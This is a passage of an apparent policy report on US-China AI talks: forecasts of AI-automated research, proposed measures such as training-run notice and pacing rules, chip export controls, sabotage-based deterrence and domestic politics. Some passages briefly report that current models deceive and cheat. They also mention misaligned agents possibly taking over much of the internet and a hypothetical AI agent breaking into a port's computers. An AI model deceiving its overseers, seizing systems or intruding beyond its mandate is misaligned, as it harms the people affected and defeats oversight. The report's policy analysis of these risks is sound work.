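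AI also still seems weak at parts of this work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one from a human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered only one technique, and models may greatly speed up research without inventing much. Phil Trammell writes in a July report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up and recombining their work.

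The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew the most dramatic conclusion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, roughly the normal pace plus 80% of the extra 0.9. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Their simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly and warned of possible errors. The forecast also shares the weaknesses of its biggest single source, METR's report on one company.

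Diplomacy may move too slowly for the Dialogue to keep up with AI research. Asia Society expects at least one to two years of talks and includes recursive self-improvement only in its "most optimistic scenario". If Lifland and colleagues are right, automated researchers would arrive before the two governments had agreed on much simpler matters. If bottlenecks like those in Trammell's report hold research back, reviews every six months might be enough. If research speed doubled, and training efficiency improved twice as fast as a result, the computation needed for a given ability would halve every four months instead of every eight, and so fall 64-fold in two years instead of eightfold.

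### A ladder of measures

Published proposals can be arranged by how much they ask of each government. Most leave the trigger vague, so the triggers below are illustrations.

| Measure | Trigger | Action | Missing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of testing methods | Either side identifies a new dangerous ability | Technical staff compare tests within a month | A Chinese government evaluator; enough staff at CAISI |
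| Notice of large training runs | A developer plans a run above a computing threshold that officials revise every six months | Its government tells the other the start date and approximate size | Laws that make developers report plans in advance |
| Common conditions for AI-run AI research | A new model surpasses its developer's earlier ones, or AI leads half of a laboratory's research | Wait before using the model to build its successor; give outside evaluators access | A shared measure of automation; independent evaluators in both countries |
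| Agreed slowdown | Outside evaluators find progress at three times its historical rate, or a developer loses control of a model and serious harm follows | Limit computing power or the time between generations | Reliable verification; power to enforce the limit on companies |

The exchange of methods could begin now, but it needs staff. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its present budget. It also recommends that CAISI write guidelines for managing rapid capability gains, which would give American officials something concrete to present at a meeting.

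Advance notice has a partial precedent in Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10^26 operations until Trump revoked it in January 2025. China's filing system covers services for the public, so it doesn't reveal a run that has only just begun. Advance notice would give the other government time to ask questions before a new model appeared, though it wouldn't stop the run. It would also make an undeclared run more suspicious if intelligence agencies found one.

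Conditions on AI-run research are newer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal "speed limit", along with auditing and outside evaluators who work inside each company. Anthropic has adopted a small version of the limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future ones. Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

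Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short and supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of runaway improvement from a critical level of ability. Over six generations, Anthropic's 14-day rule would add at most 84 days, and a 90-day rule would add up to 540. A government could act in 540 days, though a company could still use its older models in the meantime. The 14-day rule may be useful as a trial of whether staff obey such a rule and evaluators can check it.

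Measuring the trigger across two countries would be difficult, since even American companies don't yet measure it the same way. Anthropic measures the share of tasks that Claude leads. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks the use of AI agents, the number of experiments, lines of code and a capability score. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outside evaluators monitor figures like its own. CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab could start by applying one set of definitions to a small research project in each country.

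For now, the White House leaves such conditions to companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms of the White House's September accord with the industry as a call to press ahead and "police yourselves". Amodei notes that the accord does encourage steps similar to embedding evaluators. An American negotiator could describe this voluntary practice to Beijing but couldn't promise that companies would continue it.

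### The dispute over pace

People who want to slow development argue that safety research needs time to catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023 because the models were too weak to reveal much about the risks of later ones. Today's models deceive and cheat in ways researchers can study, and Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The essay, published in September, warns that a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), calls coordination to slow the race a matter of survival.

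This case depends on how developers use the time. A year would achieve little if they spent it preparing the next product and trained it later. To address this, Amodei's plan would have evaluators check that companies take adequate time to make each model safe.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports work on "pacing" but objects that nobody knows what it means or how to enforce it. A government could limit chips, the size of training runs, the use of AI in research or release dates, and each limit would favour different companies. A limit on training runs might even speed up research into efficiency. When a year-long limit ended, developers could combine that year's better methods with its new chips, and progress might jump.

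Delay makes people wait longer for better medicine or cheaper services. The other country also might not slow down. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly for this reason, and would keep American export controls while seeking coordination with Beijing. That combination is easier to defend in Washington than in Beijing, where it would look like a request that China accept second place.

The United States might be able to slow down alone for a while. *America First*, a newsletter essay, argues that the usual case for involving China rests on the fear that China will overtake the United States, and asks whether that fear is justified if only one country can produce a frontier model. If China continued at its present pace, an eight-month American lead would last 32 months with the United States slowing by a quarter, or 16 months with it slowing by half. The lead could last longer, since Chinese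 developers learn partly from American models, or end sooner if Chinese research accelerated. Slowing down alone could give the United States time to negotiate, but it could not replace an agreement for long.

On present evidence, neither government could commit to a slowdown and expect the other to believe it. Short waiting periods and notice of training runs would be easier to reverse than a slowdown if they failed, and would produce some of the information a slowdown would require.

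### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different restraint, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one country tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by covertly spoiling training runs, then by hacking power or cooling systems, and in the extreme by bombing data centres. Each country would hold back because it expected its rivals to sabotage it. The three think something like this already exists.

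Deterrence is attractive because it requires no inspectors and no trust in the other side's promises, but each side must know when the other has crossed the line. A nuclear power retaliates after a visible attack, whereas a state sabotaging a rival's AI project would have to act beforehand, based on an estimate. Suppose 1 in 20 large AI projects is a real attempt at dominance, and intelligence agencies flag 90% of those but also 10% of ordinary projects. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be real attempts.

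Automated research makes the estimate even harder, because the decisive work could take place inside an existing data centre and satellite images would show no new construction. Sabotage may only delay the work, since staff can restore a model from a copy at another site. An attack on a data centre could also start a war.

Despite these weaknesses, either government might still resort to sabotage if it became frightened enough, whether or not anyone adopted it as a doctrine. Advance notice of large training runs would lower that risk a little by giving a worried government a step to take before attacking.

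## Rivalry, chip controls and domestic politics

Giving advance notice of large training runs would require each government to tell the other about its own computing power, the resource they compete over most openly. The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips and tightened those restrictions three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

### The chip rules in force

The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 targets remote access, in which a Chinese company rents American chips in a third country instead of importing them. The rule took effect on 19 November. A law firm's client alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes these main changes:

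- Exporters anywhere need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies.
- Shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence, unless the final user belongs to an American company.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.
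- Most of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have controlled some model weights as well as chips, is gone. The Trump administration had never enforced it.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. Satellites can't reliably find data centres with fewer than about 10,000 chips of this class, so Washington will depend on operators to know their customers, which may be too much to expect. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive telling senators in December that "knowing your end users is a real problem".

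The rule would also hinder a shared register of chips. If a Chinese company declared 5,000 chips it rented in Malaysia, it would give Washington evidence against the data centre's operator. An amnesty for declared chips would solve this, but many in Congress would see it as a reward for evasion.

Chinese companies can still buy the H200 with a licence, but few of the chips have arrived. In May, Washington cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 each, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Two months later, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

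Beijing was partly responsible. It required its own import licences and made companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's Hopper family to China in its third quarter. In mid-November it told analysts that it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At about $30,000 a chip, those sales would pay for at most 80,000 chips, roughly a tenth of what Washington had approved.

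### Whether chips belong in the talks

Singer would keep chip controls out of the Dialogue and reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease controls in return for Chinese safety measures. According to Singer, the Geneva talks failed partly because the Chinese delegation had come to get the controls lifted.

The two governments have mostly kept chip controls out of their AI security talks. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said of the May summit that "we did not talk about chip export controls", according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026), and he said the September talks in New York had excluded them too. But The Next Web reported that Trump recalled discussing the H200 chip with Xi in May. Both accounts could be true if the presidents discussed chip purchases but not export controls. Keeping chips separate allowed the governments to agree on an incident channel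 in September while their dispute over chips continued.

The November rule put more strain on this arrangement. China's Foreign Ministry called it "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the presidents' consensus. The ministry hopes Washington will "work with China in the same direction", according to the English version in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Chinese text in 每日经济新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026) uses *xiang xiang er xing*, literally "walk towards each other", which suggests that both sides should give ground.

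The presidents met two days later anyway. But the same American officials work on both the talks and the restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Bessent, who leads the talks on shared risks, therefore also runs a department that helped write the newest restriction.

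Offering China chips in exchange for safety commitments would give Beijing a reason to accept limits it dislikes, and the two governments have traded relief from export controls before. In November 2025, Washington suspended for one year a rule extending its Entity List to companies majority-owned by listed ones, while Beijing suspended new export controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics.

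Trading chip sales for safety measures is harder than trading them for rare earths. China could quietly stop testing its models after the chips were delivered, and Washington couldn't take them back. China also has its own reasons to keep its models from helping terrorists. If Washington allowed chip sales in return for that, Beijing would have an incentive to withhold other safety measures until it got another concession.

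Beijing may not want the trade. Stanciuc describes chip controls as the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. But *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026), by the research firm Trivium China, concluded in May that relief from the controls was no longer a top priority because Beijing was determined to become self-reliant. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) also found less urgency. Beijing's limits on H200 imports support this reading.

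Chipmaking equipment probably matters more to Beijing. Just before the May summit, China's Commerce Ministry attacked the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would tighten controls on this equipment and press the Netherlands and Japan to do the same (The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*). To interest Beijing, a trade might have to include this equipment, which would help China make its own advanced chips for years.

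McGuire would instead tighten controls, on the theory that a lead of 18 to 24 months would let the United States be careful and give China a reason to bargain. The November rule follows his advice on controls, but there is little sign yet that a lead makes Washington more careful. With American models about eight months ahead, the administration has cited the race with China in rejecting calls from industry to slow down (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Trump was also reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). McGuire could reply that eight months is too short a lead for anyone to relax, but a president who wants to preserve an eight-month lead may be just as reluctant to risk one of eighteen months.

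The experience of 2026 favours keeping chips out of the talks while they deal with warnings and testing methods. This would not work for a limit on training runs, which would restrict how companies use their chips. The two sides could hardly negotiate such a limit without discussing how many chips each has.

### What the leader and the follower want

Estimates of the gap between the two countries' models depend on who is measuring:

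| Estimate | Gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own estimate for its V4 model, April 2026 | 3 to 6 months | The company chose the tests |
| CAISI, on the same model | About 8 months | Depends on giving five fields equal weight |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 | An average can hide recent changes |

These estimates compare released models. If American laboratories hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese ones do, the true gap is wider.

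A gap of the same number of months can also mean a bigger difference in ability than before. At the rates METR estimated for Anthropic's models, eight months of progress used to add about 10 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, and now adds about 19.

The gap in computing power is larger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China 15%. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world total, and Chinese owners have reasons to avoid being counted. In the November interview on AsiaOne, Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and the technology around them.

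The country that leads in AI tends to see its own practices as the natural standard. According to Lawder, Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be talks if China were ahead, and that Washington would set out American best practices and values and "roll those out to the world". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote the same week, in Concordia AI's translation, that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Cai wants reciprocal exchange and a role for developing countries.

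A rule with identical terms for both sides can still favour one of them. A joint pause in large training runs would preserve the American lead. But a cap on the size of training runs, set at a level only American companies had reached, would let Chinese companies catch up, and Washington would probably refuse it.

This problem mainly affects reciprocal limits and shared thresholds. An incident warning helps the country that receives it whether or not that country is ahead.

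### The case against talks

Some American sceptics think China would use the Dialogue to gather intelligence. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May that he doubted China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought talks would probably involve intellectual property theft. A Chinese official could learn a good deal from how American testers measure models' hacking abilities, including which abilities worry them. To reduce this risk, Singer proposes limiting the agenda and having American developers help decide what officials may reveal. This is a reasonable safeguard for general testing methods but a weaker one for results on unreleased models.

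A further objection is that talks give China prestige by presenting its government, which uses AI for censorship and surveillance, as one of the two that should set terms for everyone else. Beijing seems to value this status. In May, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent Chinese think tank, argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective governance of AI. But a warning that prevents a crisis is worth the prestige that talks give China, which it can also seek through WAICO or the UN.

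Sceptics also suspect that Beijing would keep talks going to delay American restrictions. The exchange of suspensions in November 2025 shows that negotiations can delay them. But China got little delay in 2026. American agencies accused Chinese companies of improper distillation less than two weeks before the New York talks, and Commerce issued its chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

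Opinion in the Senate does not follow party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, told Semafor that the two countries needed dialogue to set some parameters. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted to know more about them.

### How talks became leverage in August 2022

China's Foreign Ministry responded to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan by cancelling three military channels and suspending five kinds of cooperation. Some took more than two years to recover:

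| Channel | First full meeting or call afterwards | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | July 2023 | 11 months |
| Defence policy talks | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Work against illegal drugs | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Talks on safety at sea | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Calls between regional military commanders | September 2024 | 25 months |

Beijing probably chose to suspend the climate and drug talks, which had nothing to do with Taiwan, because Washington valued them. The United States badly wanted Chinese help in stopping the chemicals that criminals use to make fentanyl, an opioid that was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. When Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restart the drug talks, the Commerce Department removed a Chinese police forensic institute from the Entity List. Beijing had named the listing as an obstacle, so it got a change in American export controls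 in return for reopening a channel it had closed.

Washington also uses meetings as leverage. In February 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because of the spy balloon.

Beijing could target the AI incident channel in the same way. The more American officials come to rely on it, the more Beijing could gain by suspending it. Suppose that during a dispute over Taiwan, an American laboratory's AI agent got into a Chinese port's computers. If China had stopped answering the channel, Chinese commanders might mistake the intrusion for preparation for war.

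The two governments could reduce this danger by declaring now that the channel will stay open even if the rest of the Dialogue stops. They could also have duty officers run it, so that there are no high-profile meetings to cancel. Neither step would force anyone to answer, but a government that closed the channel after making the declaration would be breaking its word.

### Trump, Congress and the Nvidia inquiry

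Trump told APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). For now, his position rules out jointly written limits on American companies and any plan to turn a bilateral rule into a UN one. It leaves room for warnings and parallel action, which don't require a common rule.

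Many in Congress want stricter chip controls than the president does. Before the May summit, Representative Gregory Meeks introduced a bill to block exports of the H200 to China, as BISI's *Trump-Xi Summit* notes. If such a ban became law, no president could offer the chips in a bargain. Congress also controls CAISI's budget, and the Senate would have to approve a formal treaty by a two-thirds vote.

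An inquiry into Nvidia has made lawmakers even warier. On 1 December House members questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in private for more than 11 hours. Two days later the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public about smuggled chips and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Senators also asked about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence.

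Huang said he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, but that Nvidia had followed the export rules. Mollman and Feldman report that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

The senators disagreed about AI in general but agreed about China. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, wants to rein in "unlimited development" of AI, but she also said she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States.

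The hearing could make technical exchange harder, although it was not about the Dialogue. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has also demanded the letters that would show what the Commerce Department told Nvidia. The department also houses CAISI and decides whether an American laboratory may share unpublished technology with a Chinese one on the Entity List. Its officials now have a strong reason to refuse permission, even when the purpose is safety.

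One of Nvidia's responses to the smuggling might eventually help with verification. Huang told the committee about Fleet Intelligence, which helps to check the identity and location of chips. A shared register of data centres would need something similar. But Huang admitted that some countries might not accept the technology, and Beijing has already questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in its chips.

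### Development and security in Beijing

China's public debate focuses more on how to balance development and security than on whether to talk to Washington. Official documents usually mention development and security together. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. That August the government set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Officials who must meet it have little reason to support a slowdown.

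In September 2026 China's Foreign Ministry rejected American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering", Curi and Caputo report. An agreed slowdown therefore faces opposition from both governments, even though Xi talks more readily than Trump about safeguards. At the White House that month, Xi said the two countries had the "capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" (The Business Times). In May, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off". His remark is consistent with testing models before release, but he did not suggest slowing development.

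The scholars whom Concordia AI translated that month also favoured limited cooperation. Xiao Qian called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and criticised the idea of an AI race for increasing mistrust. Cai argued that both countries become less secure as each seeks security through a technological lead. These scholars don't speak for the government, and Chinese officials who oppose talks may be less likely to publish their reasons.

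Cai also warned that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. Because *anquan* means both safety and security, suspicion of security arguments can easily spread to safety work. In its statement on the chip rule, the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national *anquan*. Chinese officials who support an American proposal for talks on AI *anquan* have to explain why it isn't another pretext for restrictions.

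Incident reporting could suffer most. A Chinese laboratory that lost control of a model would have to worry that its own regulators might restrict its work. If the report reached Washington through the channel, American officials might also cite it as grounds for sanctions. The US administration could ease the worry about sanctions by promising not to use incident reports as evidence in export-control cases, though Congress might not let it keep that promise.
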